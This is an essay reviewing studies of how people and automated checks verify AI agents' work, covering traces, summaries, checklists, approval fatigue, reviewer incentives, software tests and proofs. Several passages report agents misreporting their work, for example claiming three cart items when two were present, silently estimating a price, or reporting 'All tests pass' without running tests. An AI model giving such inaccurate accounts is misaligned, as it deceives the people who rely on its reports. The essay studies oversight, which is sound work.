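Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran three studies of the browser agent Magentic-UI. In the first, twelve employees of a large technology company asked the agent how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save with annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets if they went four times a year. The participants ran two other tasks at the same time, and they could edit the agent's plan, watch it browse and try again. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which affected six participants, was that the agent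 couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer.

The guess is easy to miss. Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $25 for the five-year-old, the two-year-old gets in free, and passes for the family cost $300. Four visits would cost $420 in day tickets, so the passes would save $120. If the agent guesses a youth price of $30, it reports a saving of $140, which looks just as plausible.

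| What the reviewer sees | How the guess could come to light | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| The result alone | The reviewer looks up the prices and redoes the sum | Every step behind the total |
| The full trace | One line records a failed search and an estimate | Pages the agent never opened, and any line the reviewer skims past |
| A summary | The agent happens to mention the guess | Most of the agent's steps |
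| Cited evidence | The adult price has a source and the youth price has none | Better sources that the agent did not use |
| Requirements and assumptions | The list includes "youth ticket costs $30" | Assumptions missing from the list, and requirements ticked by mistake |

### Results, traces and summaries

People who see only an answer may have little basis for judging it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates AI answers to science and maths problems that most of them could not solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The 25 people who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones, so they were close to guessing. Another 25, who also saw the model's full written reasoning, accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the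 wrong ones. With a summary of the reasoning, the figures were 66% and 51%.

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but these figures show an increase only for correct answers. The full reasoning seems to have helped a little, though not with catching errors. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so chance could explain part of the difference.

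An agent's trace also records events outside the model, such as the pages the agent opened, and a reviewer can compare these with the agent's text. In the aquarium study, one participant had the agent order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote in its trace that it had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

Reviewers need patience to find the useful part of a trace. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents. The average run had about 12 steps, but a reviewer needed only three of them to check how the agent had reached its answer. The other steps included loading homepages, scrolling and searches that found nothing useful.

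A trace works much better when the software marks the errors. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a user who saw three errors highlighted in red on a diagram of a coding agent's run. The user worked out that the agent had finished its investigation but failed to turn the results into a webpage, and that it needed permission to write files. These were visible failures, and the same highlighting would not have caught an estimated ticket price.

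The summary at the end of a run is usually the agent's own account of its work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with the logs of thousands of real programming sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

That figure is not alarming in itself, because any summary has to leave things out. A more worrying finding is that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. For example, an agent that planned to look up the youth price but estimated it instead might still report a lookup. One programming agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how often such claims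 are false, because the AI model they used to compare claims with logs agreed with a human coder on only 56% of a sample.

A report that omits many of the agent's actions isn't much of a warning sign either. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

### Cited evidence

Sources let a reviewer check an agent's claim, provided the reviewer opens them. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which sources made people more confident and people often left the links unopened. Those who checked the sources got better at telling when to rely on an answer, but they still accepted some wrong answers.

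The form of the evidence also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third read an AI-written explanation.

| Evidence | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers judged correctly | Answers accepted |
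|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people shown explanations were clearly worse at spotting wrong answers. They accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers (estimated from the averages), compared with about 25% for people shown the whole article and 20% for people shown passages. Estimated sensitivity was about 1.8 to 2.0 in every group, so the explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept answers.

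These explanations were an especially hard test. The prompt told the AI to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but the instructions to participants described the explanation as a check by a different AI. An explanation written to find faults might have done less harm. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read arguments both for and against an answer accepted 47% of the wrong answers, while those who read only arguments in favour accepted 58%.

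Passages may work less well when an answer draws on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. People judged these answers most accurately with the whole text, though its advantage over passages could be due to chance.

Even a link to the right page may not be enough to check a web agent's work, because the page can open without the filters and search terms the agent used. One agent in the study by Zhang and colleagues looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. Their tool, HANSEL, reopens each important page as the agent left it and highlights the relevant details, so a reviewer can see the wrong location in the search box.

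Fourteen people tried both HANSEL and ordinary links, with the full trace available each time. With HANSEL, they took an average of 130 seconds instead of 168 to reach a correct answer, and they rated their confidence at 6.05 out of 7 instead of 4.82. When the agent was wrong, they gave the right answer in 68% of cases with HANSEL and 61% with links, a difference of two cases out of 28. Some participants had only checked that the agent took the steps they expected.

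### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared three kinds of overview by hand and showed each one alongside the full trace. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum membership would bring no guests.

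Twelve employees, eight of whom had taken part in the aquarium study, judged three finished tasks with each design. Two of the three answers were wrong.

| Design | Wrong answers identified | Right answers judged correctly | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 |

People using the specification also judged all the right answers correctly, so they did not catch more errors just by rejecting more work. But each design had its own tasks, and some may have been harder than others. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct response. With about two dozen judgements of wrong answers per design, the ranking is tentative but worth following up.

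A checklist can also hide an error. The researchers filled in the specification from the trace, so they ticked any requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

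In the aquarium task, a sensible process is to find the price of the passes, find the price of day tickets, multiply by four and subtract. The agent can follow these steps with a real youth price or a guessed one, and a flowchart of the main steps may look the same in both cases. The reviewer sees from the flowchart that the agent had a workable method and takes this as proof that the answer is right.

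The experiment with exam problems supports the same conclusion. When people said that the model's full reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer, they judged 87% of the answers to be correct, and 56% of their judgements were accurate. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they judged only 36% of the answers to be correct, and 67% of their judgements were accurate. Some may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer, so these figures don't prove that the reasoning persuaded them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also links higher trust in a model's reasoning to finding fewer of its errors. It warns that readers may assume a missing step was too obvious to mention and never question the premise behind it.

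Missing steps are a particular problem with traces, because a trace records only what the agent did. In most of the failed tuna searches, the agent never scrolled down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible. Every recorded step in such a trace can be real and sensible, so to find the error the reviewer has to think of the step that is missing. One participant complained that with citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through".

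Still, hiding the process caused its own problems. Participants found the specification disjointed, and they turned to the original trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Eight participants ranked the designs by how well they would support checking, and the original trace had the best average rank, although it came last in the whole group's overall preferences.

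Participants had some reason to want an overview of the agent's process. One caught an error by noticing a missing step. The task was to find hikes recommended by people with children, but the agent had not read the reviews to see whether the people who wrote them had children. An overview can expose a bad method, but it gives little indication of whether the agent carried out a good method properly.

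### Linking the checklist to the trace

The third study tested a new interface meant to combine the strengths of these designs. It placed the requirements and assumptions below the full trace, and clicking on one brought up the relevant step and screenshot. It also marked whether each requirement was met, contradicted or unknown, so that information the agent hadn't found would stand out. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half the answers were wrong.

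When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The researchers report a Hedges' g of −0.65, which means the new interface was faster by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, after a slight correction for small samples. Researchers usually call this a medium effect. This comparison excludes the errors that participants missed.

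Accuracy was only slightly higher with the new interface (77%) than with the old one (73%; g = 0.18). Going by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

Confidence changed in a more worrying way, as this table of average ratings out of 7 shows.

| Judgement | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
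| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The increase for wrong answers corresponds to a g of 0.85, a large effect. With the old interface, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. That doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new interface, this difference disappeared. These figures come from only 11 missed errors per interface, and the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The plausible range for the gain in speed includes zero.

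Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have added to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check things with a clear answer, such as whether sums were right or a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Someone checking the aquarium answer this way would find that the arithmetic was correct, but could miss that the agent had made up the price it used.

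The study may understate how much a better interface could help, because participants could use a browser and many carried out the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### When the requester's criteria change

A checklist is useful only if it lists what the requester wants, and that can change once the requester has something to look at. In the aquarium study, participants added dishes to a food order after seeing the menu and asked for results in a new format. When a restaurant's website caused trouble, one asked for a table comparing several sellers instead. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price, so no single total would have satisfied all three.

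People can also find it hard to describe what they want. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports on 31 people who tried agents. Some who made slides wanted to edit them directly because they thought it would be too hard to explain to the agent what needed improving.

When a request leaves something unspecified, the agent's assumption may depend on incidental details of a website's design. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and Magentic-UI consistently assumed the family lived in Washington. The aquarium requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently assumed the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants in the aquarium study noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they were watching at the right moment. An explicit list of assumptions would give the other participants a chance to object.

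Error detection is also harder to measure when the requester's criteria change. A requester who changes their mind and rejects a result has not necessarily caught an error, since the agent may have done exactly what they first asked. A checklist based on the original request could also have every item ticked for a result the requester no longer wants. Some participants in the third study wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent redo the work to match.

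The checklist experiments avoided this difficulty by giving participants questions with fixed answers instead of using the participants' own questions. Several participants expected the assumptions to be more useful in their own work, where they would care which choice the agent had made.

### Longer traces and AI overseers

Companies also use AI models to review other models' work, and a longer trace can affect those reviewers differently than human ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers, with no human judges. Each model had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements, such as a price limit. When a recommendation did, the model could always see a customer review that revealed the problem.

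The researchers kept the recommendations and reviews the same and varied the trace. Some recommendations came with no trace, and others came with a brief or detailed account of the checks the assistant had supposedly made. When a recommendation was wrong, the longest trace included a specific claim that the assistant had verified the requirement the recommendation failed to meet.

The longer traces did not make the models miss more errors. When the reviews were not labelled with the restaurant they described, the models caught 99% of the wrong recommendations without a trace and all of them with the longest one. Their ability to tell right from wrong recommendations did not decline (sensitivity was 2.42 without a trace and 2.68 with the longest), but they became much more inclined to reject (the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58). As a result, they rejected 60% of the correct recommendations,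 up from 39%.

The models varied widely around this average. One model from Alibaba's Qwen family went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two Anthropic models barely changed.

In about 60% of the false alarms, the model's explanation was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated this explanation and greatly reduced false alarms, but three of the models still rejected more correct work as the traces grew longer. They often treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

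So a longer account of checking made these models more suspicious, whereas a sensible-looking process often reassured the people in the Microsoft studies. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The models were always shown the decisive review, while the people checking the aquarium answer needed a price that the agent had never found.

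## Time, attention and the reasons to check

Some people said that in everyday life they wouldn't redo an agent's task just to check its answer. That may have been sensible, because checking takes time and most checks find no errors.

### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making when

p × h × L > C

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, h is the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, L is the loss that catching it avoids, and C is the cost of the check.

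Suppose an agent gets 2% of its outputs wrong, a check catches 40% of the errors, and each missed error costs the company $5,000. Checking one output then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $40. If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, the company gains from the check as long as it takes less than 40 minutes.

The reviewer may have much less reason to make the check. If they bear only 5% of the loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus, the check is worth $2 to them, or two minutes of their time at the same hourly rate. A reviewer who stops after two minutes may have been concentrating well. Stopping is rational for them, although the company would want them to keep looking.

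An inattentive reviewer, by contrast, has good reason to check and may intend to, but looks at the screen without taking it in. A break or a clearer warning might help. Someone with little to gain from checking needs paid time to do it or a larger stake in the result. Both approve the same wrong output, so a manager can't tell from a list of approvals which problem a reviewer has.

The formula can also help a manager choose between checks. In the invoice job, opening all 400 documents for 30 seconds each would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which costs €200 at €60 an hour. If this catches a wrongly entered credit note nine times in ten, and the company would otherwise overpay by €2,400, the check is worth doing only when the chance of such a mistake is above about 9%. Searching the folder for the word "credit" might take two minutes and cost €2, though the manager would have to think of credit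 notes first. If the search works equally well, it is worth doing even when the chance is only one in a thousand.

Reviewers rarely know p or h, and missed errors make p look lower than it is. When deciding whether a check is worthwhile, they should also count the time lost to false alarms.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a similar model for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

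P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the human are right, λ is the cost of the human's effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. For example, suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and a worker 80% of the time. A right answer earns the worker 20 cents, a wrong one costs them 20 cents, and they value the effort of working it out at 5 cents. The last term is 5/40, or 12.5 percentage points, so the worker should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 67.5% of the time. They accept this one, although their own answer would more often be right. So people can rely too much on an AI even if they know exactly how accurate it is.

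### Dangerous commands and approval fatigue

Reading an approval prompt takes only seconds, so a user who would bear the full loss from a dangerous command should read nearly every prompt. Suppose reading one takes five seconds, or about 8 cents' worth of time, and reveals nine in ten dangerous commands, each of which would cost the user $5,000. Reading is then worthwhile even if only one prompt in 50,000 is dangerous.

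In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test of how people handle approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The command never ran, even if they approved it.

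People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for this tendency to stop paying close attention to what one approves.

Tiredness is only one possible explanation for the fall. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester might reasonably conclude that the next one is harmless too and stop reading. This would resemble the prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. The testers who saw a dangerous command late may also have differed from those who saw it early, because testers who approve everything immediately get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared.

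The testers also had little reason to care what the command would do. They were working in an environment built for the study, with no code or data of their own to lose, so L was close to zero. A developer might read more carefully on their own computer, or less carefully with nobody evaluating them. Anthropic published the result in a post announcing that an automated check would replace most of these prompts, so it had an interest in a low figure. The post also doesn't give the testers' false alarm rate, so it is unclear whether they failed to recognise danger or were simply inclined to approve. Still, 910 people approved a command that was supposed to be obviously dangerous, and the setting is unlikely to explain all of those approvals.

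In real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because if only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude Code presented. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and reading one can keep the agent from working for a long time in the wrong direction. Plans are also easier to have an opinion about, and a user who rejects one may just want something different. The 39% shows that users don't approve everything by reflex, but it doesn't show that they are good at finding errors in plans.

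Many users had decided in advance not to look at individual commands. According to Anthropic, 62% had used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A more noticeable prompt might help someone who is tired, but these users would not see it.

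### How experienced developers save effort

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 saved effort in subtler ways. The researchers distinguish four forms of oversight: developers set limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed the result.

Much of the planning was meant to reduce the work of reviewing. Developers broke large jobs into small ones that changed fewer files and that they could test separately. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is also why developers rarely watched the agent, since small tasks finish quickly and developers can look at the result instead.

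Review still took a lot of time and attention. The agents produced a lot of code, and developers found it harder to follow than their own. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Corrections added to the work because an agent might change other things while fixing a problem. If a full review takes 20 minutes and the agent needs three rounds of corrections, a developer who rereads everything each time spends 80 minutes. Otherwise, the developer has to trust that the agent changed only what it was supposed to.

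The developers described four shortcuts for reviewing results.

| Shortcut | What it saves | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the plan as a faithful account of the work | Reading the code | The agent departed from the plan |
| Treat passed tests as a guarantee | Reading the code | The defect is silent |
| Skim the output, the agent's reasons and its summary | Checking the details | The mistake is in a detail, or the summary is wrong |
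| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Learning the subject | The agent makes a mistake that only an expert would notice |

The second shortcut is only as good as the tests. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests covered everything the designers wanted. Reviewers would then have to check the tests instead of the code, and someone would still have to think of cases such as refunds or back-to-back classes.

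With the fourth shortcut, developers check least when they are least able to judge the work. This can be rational for the individual, because a check with a low h is worth little. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Reading every line takes the same time whether or not the reader knows Go, but is much less likely to catch an error if they don't. An hour of review by a colleague who knows Go would probably be worth more than another hour by this developer.

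The stakes also affected how closely developers checked the agent's work. One developer was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Another approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can fully review. That seems fair for a prototype, but we can't tell from the interviews how many errors the shortcuts let through in serious work. Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would make the shortcuts more tempting and probably less reliable.

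### When checking takes longer than doing the work

A thorough check can take more time than the agent saves. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. A company that reported only the three minutes would greatly overestimate its savings.

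AI-drafted replies to patients may have the same problem. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, and warns that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A physician who starts from such a draft has to read it, recognise that it takes the wrong approach, delete it and write the reply anyway.

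Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) didn't time anyone in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, however. They used about 144,000 of the conversations as training data and drew their test sets from the remaining 2,000. An AI model compared each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and estimated how much the clinician would have to delete and add.

On 100 partly synthetic messages, the clinician would keep only about 20% of the best commercial model's draft, and that text would cover about 43% of the reply they wanted. The researchers interpret the combined score of 0.26 as 26% less editing work.

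When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was only 0.24. Clinicians evidently answer the same message in quite different ways, and might accept a good draft that they wouldn't have written themselves, so the draft's low score doesn't mean that most of it was wrong.

The study therefore shows that drafts often differ from what clinicians would write, but not that using them takes more time. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that editing 75% of a message might take longer than writing a new one, and guessed that a draft becomes really useful when less than 30% needs changing. He also said that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. The team still plans to measure how long the editing takes.

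Even a measured time saving would need careful interpretation. Suppose writing a reply takes four minutes, skimming and sending a draft takes one, and checking the draft properly against the patient's record takes five. A physician saves three minutes per message by skimming but loses a minute by checking. The time saved comes entirely from skipping the check, yet anyone who looked only at average time would count it as a success.

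Verification can also tire people. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Help Hurts*, gave 60 participants three Python tasks and compared working without AI to three ways of using the same AI model: suggestions inside the code editor, a chat window, and a more structured way of giving instructions. AI assistance reduced the workload and helped people finish faster and produce more correct code. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and a measure of "verification load" statistically accounted for part of the rise.

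This measure combines failed attempts, the time before the code first compiled, how much code people rewrote, and how often they paused or switched. A difficult task could increase all of these and also tire people, even if they did little checking. The experiment varied the kind of assistance rather than the amount of checking, so it can't show that checking caused the fatigue. Nearly all of the experiment took place in a single session, which is short compared with a week of reviewing.

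*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased programmers' workload when they had to understand code. This was true even of experienced programmers, and reaction times were still about 7% longer after the AI was removed. An AI that writes code does part of the programmer's job, but one that explains code leaves the programmer to understand both the code and the explanation, and to compare them. Reviewing an agent's work seems closer to the second case.

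### Whether pay and accountability help

If people skip checks because they have little to gain, paying them for accuracy should help. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence level, and chose whether to accept the answer or classify the image themselves.

The first group received 6p for each right answer. The second received 3p, plus 3p if they chose to solve the task themselves. The third received 3p, plus 6p if they chose to solve it themselves on an image where the AI was unsure.

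| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI's answer accepted directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Right answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer directly, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Some participants admitted that they chose to solve a task only to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. The 45% figure overstates this gaming, because people who solve more tasks themselves will also reach the AI's answer more often through their own work.

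The targeted bonus did better, with a gain of about seven points on the images where human judgement was most useful. It also raised participants' mental workload and slowed them down. Holstein and colleagues report the gain as statistically clear, but it is only a quarter of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance with 60 people in each group. The drop in direct acceptance is far too large to be chance.

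*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

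In the third study, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with access to the AI answered 11% of the questions correctly without money at stake and 16% with it. With money at stake, they consulted the AI for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%. But people without the AI answered 27–28% correctly and declined 32–41%, with or without the money. In another study, where the advice appeared automatically, the stakes raised correct answers from 7% to 14%.

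So even small payments can make people rely less on bad advice. Larger stakes, such as a job, might do more than ten cents. But doubting an AI that is almost always wrong can help people far more often than doubting a reliable agent would.

Other experiments give mixed results. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, wrong AI answers lowered accuracy even when participants received payment and feedback on each item. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for accuracy neither significantly raised raters' overall accuracy nor reduced overreliance, though it seemed to help with harder examples. The paper contrasts this result with an earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which a larger bonus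 did reduce overreliance.

These results make more sense if pay mainly affects how hard people try. A bonus gives the reviewer a bigger share of L but doesn't directly improve h. It could help a lot with a dangerous command that anyone would recognise on reading it. It would probably help less with the timetable function in the silent-defect experiment, because a reviewer who tries harder still might not think to test two back-to-back classes. None of these experiments paid people to find errors in an agent's work, so this is a prediction.

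The evidence on accountability is weaker. Software practitioners interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said being answerable for AI-generated work made them spend more effort verifying it. One described going through the result line by line and having to "work harder" with AI than before. The interviews show effort and strain but don't measure whether the practitioners caught more errors.

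Employers can also create incentives that discourage checking. In a survey of 230 US bank professionals reported by American Banker, 34% named deference to AI as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, and 27% named misaligned incentives. The two problems may overlap. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, the company behind the survey, said that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI.

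### Why rare errors make accuracy pay expensive

Another drawback of paying for accuracy is that the payment needed to motivate checking rises as agents improve. Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 and catches 40% of errors, and the company pays a fixed amount for each output that is correct after review. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of payment by four percentage points, so the payment must be at least $25 to make checking worthwhile. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the payment must be at least $250, and at 0.1% it must be at least $2,500. The company would pay nearly all of this money for outputs that were already correct before review.

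Yin, Su and Li prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) that the problem affects every payment rule that depends only on whether the final outputs are correct. A better rule might make the cost grow more slowly, but the cost still grows without limit as the agent's errors become rarer.

The company could instead pay reviewers only when they catch one of the agent's errors. With an error rate of 1%, a $250 bounty would cost an average of $1 per output. But a reviewer who checked everything would earn it only once in 250 outputs, which may be too rare to keep anyone interested. Somebody would also have to confirm each catch.

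Yin and colleagues propose inserting errors whose corrections the company already knows, and paying reviewers a bonus for fixing them. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, a $50 bonus is enough to justify the $1 check, however rare the agent's own mistakes are. The reviewer earns the bonus about once in 50 outputs, so it again costs the company an average of $1 per output. The model assumes that reviewers know these rates and respond rationally to them. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, a reviewer can collect the bonus with a quick check that would miss a credit note entered as a charge.

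## What automated checks can and cannot establish

As agents improve, paying people to look for errors costs more per error found, while software can repeat the same check thousands of times. Companies therefore hand much of the checking to rules, tests, machine-checked proofs and other AI models. Each of these compares the work with something somebody wrote down, which may be incomplete or wrong.

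| Check | What a pass establishes | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or permission filter | The action fits an allowed pattern, or no forbidden one | Whether the patterns cover the real dangers |
| Software test | The program gave the expected result on the inputs tried | Whether those inputs and results reflect what the requester needs |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the definitions and the rules of logic | Whether the statement means what its author intended |
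| AI reviewer | A model found no reason to object | Whether the model had the right information and drew the right conclusion |

### Rules and permission filters

The simplest filters look for a pattern in an action. In Claude Code, a user can write a rule that lets the agent run any command starting with "python" without asking. If a command passes, the user knows little more than that it starts with "python". The program it runs might add up a column or delete the whole folder. Anthropic therefore has Claude Code ignore such rules while its automated check is on.

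Even a precise pattern can miss what makes an action dangerous. The command for a routine upload to a team's private repository can look almost identical to one that could leak the same code by uploading it to a public repository. Claude Code's check now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before it allows an upload.

Somebody also has to keep the patterns up to date. A rule that flags every document with "credit" in its heading would have caught the accounts manager's credit note, but it would miss a German supplier's credit note headed "Gutschrift".

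### Software tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It is worth checking that the test actually runs.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an earlier study of AI code reviewers by Jin and Chen. Many of the programs came from Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a collection of short Python exercises. The study had 533 pairs from this collection, each with a supposedly correct program, a buggy one and three assertions to tell them apart. The assertions were inside a function named "check" that the study's code never called, so they never ran.

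Every program that loaded therefore passed, including all 533 "correct" programs and 252 buggy ones. When Farrag added the missing call, 507 of the "correct" programs passed and none of the buggy ones did. Running the tests on one program known to be wrong would have revealed the problem.

Tests that do run can still be too weak. Farrag also found that 35 of the 40 buggy programs in QuixBugs, another collection in the study, passed their tests. The same weakness affects SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that asks agents to fix reported problems in open-source software. People had screened its tests for fairness, but other researchers then wrote stricter tests for the same problems, called SWE-ABS. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that the stricter tests rejected 2,682 of 14,446 fixes that had passed the original ones, or about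 19%.

Stricter tests can also reject good work. The SWE-ABS tests are based on the fix that the software's developers adopted, so they sometimes check for details that were not in the problem report. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 fixes that had failed these tests and judged eight to be correct. In seven of these cases, the test required a detail such as the name of an internal function or the wording of a message. The researchers also rechecked 30 fixes that had passed and found three to be wrong.

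That left 55 fixes they considered wrong, 52 of which had failed a stricter test. An AI model then compared the failed tests with the problem reports. It classified the tested behaviour as clearly required by the report in only six cases, not required in 32, and unclear in the rest. No person repeated this comparison, so the numbers are uncertain, but they show that people need to interpret failed tests as well as passed ones. For example, a test with a refund would have exposed the billing function's defect, but only because the brief specified that refunds count.

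### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, which no set of tests can do. Lean, a programming language mathematicians use to write proofs, checks that every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Lean would almost certainly have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign.

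The credit note mistake is also a sign error, but Lean couldn't catch it. A proof that the spreadsheet's total equals the sum of its rows would be valid with either sign, because the arithmetic doesn't show whether document 217 is a credit note.

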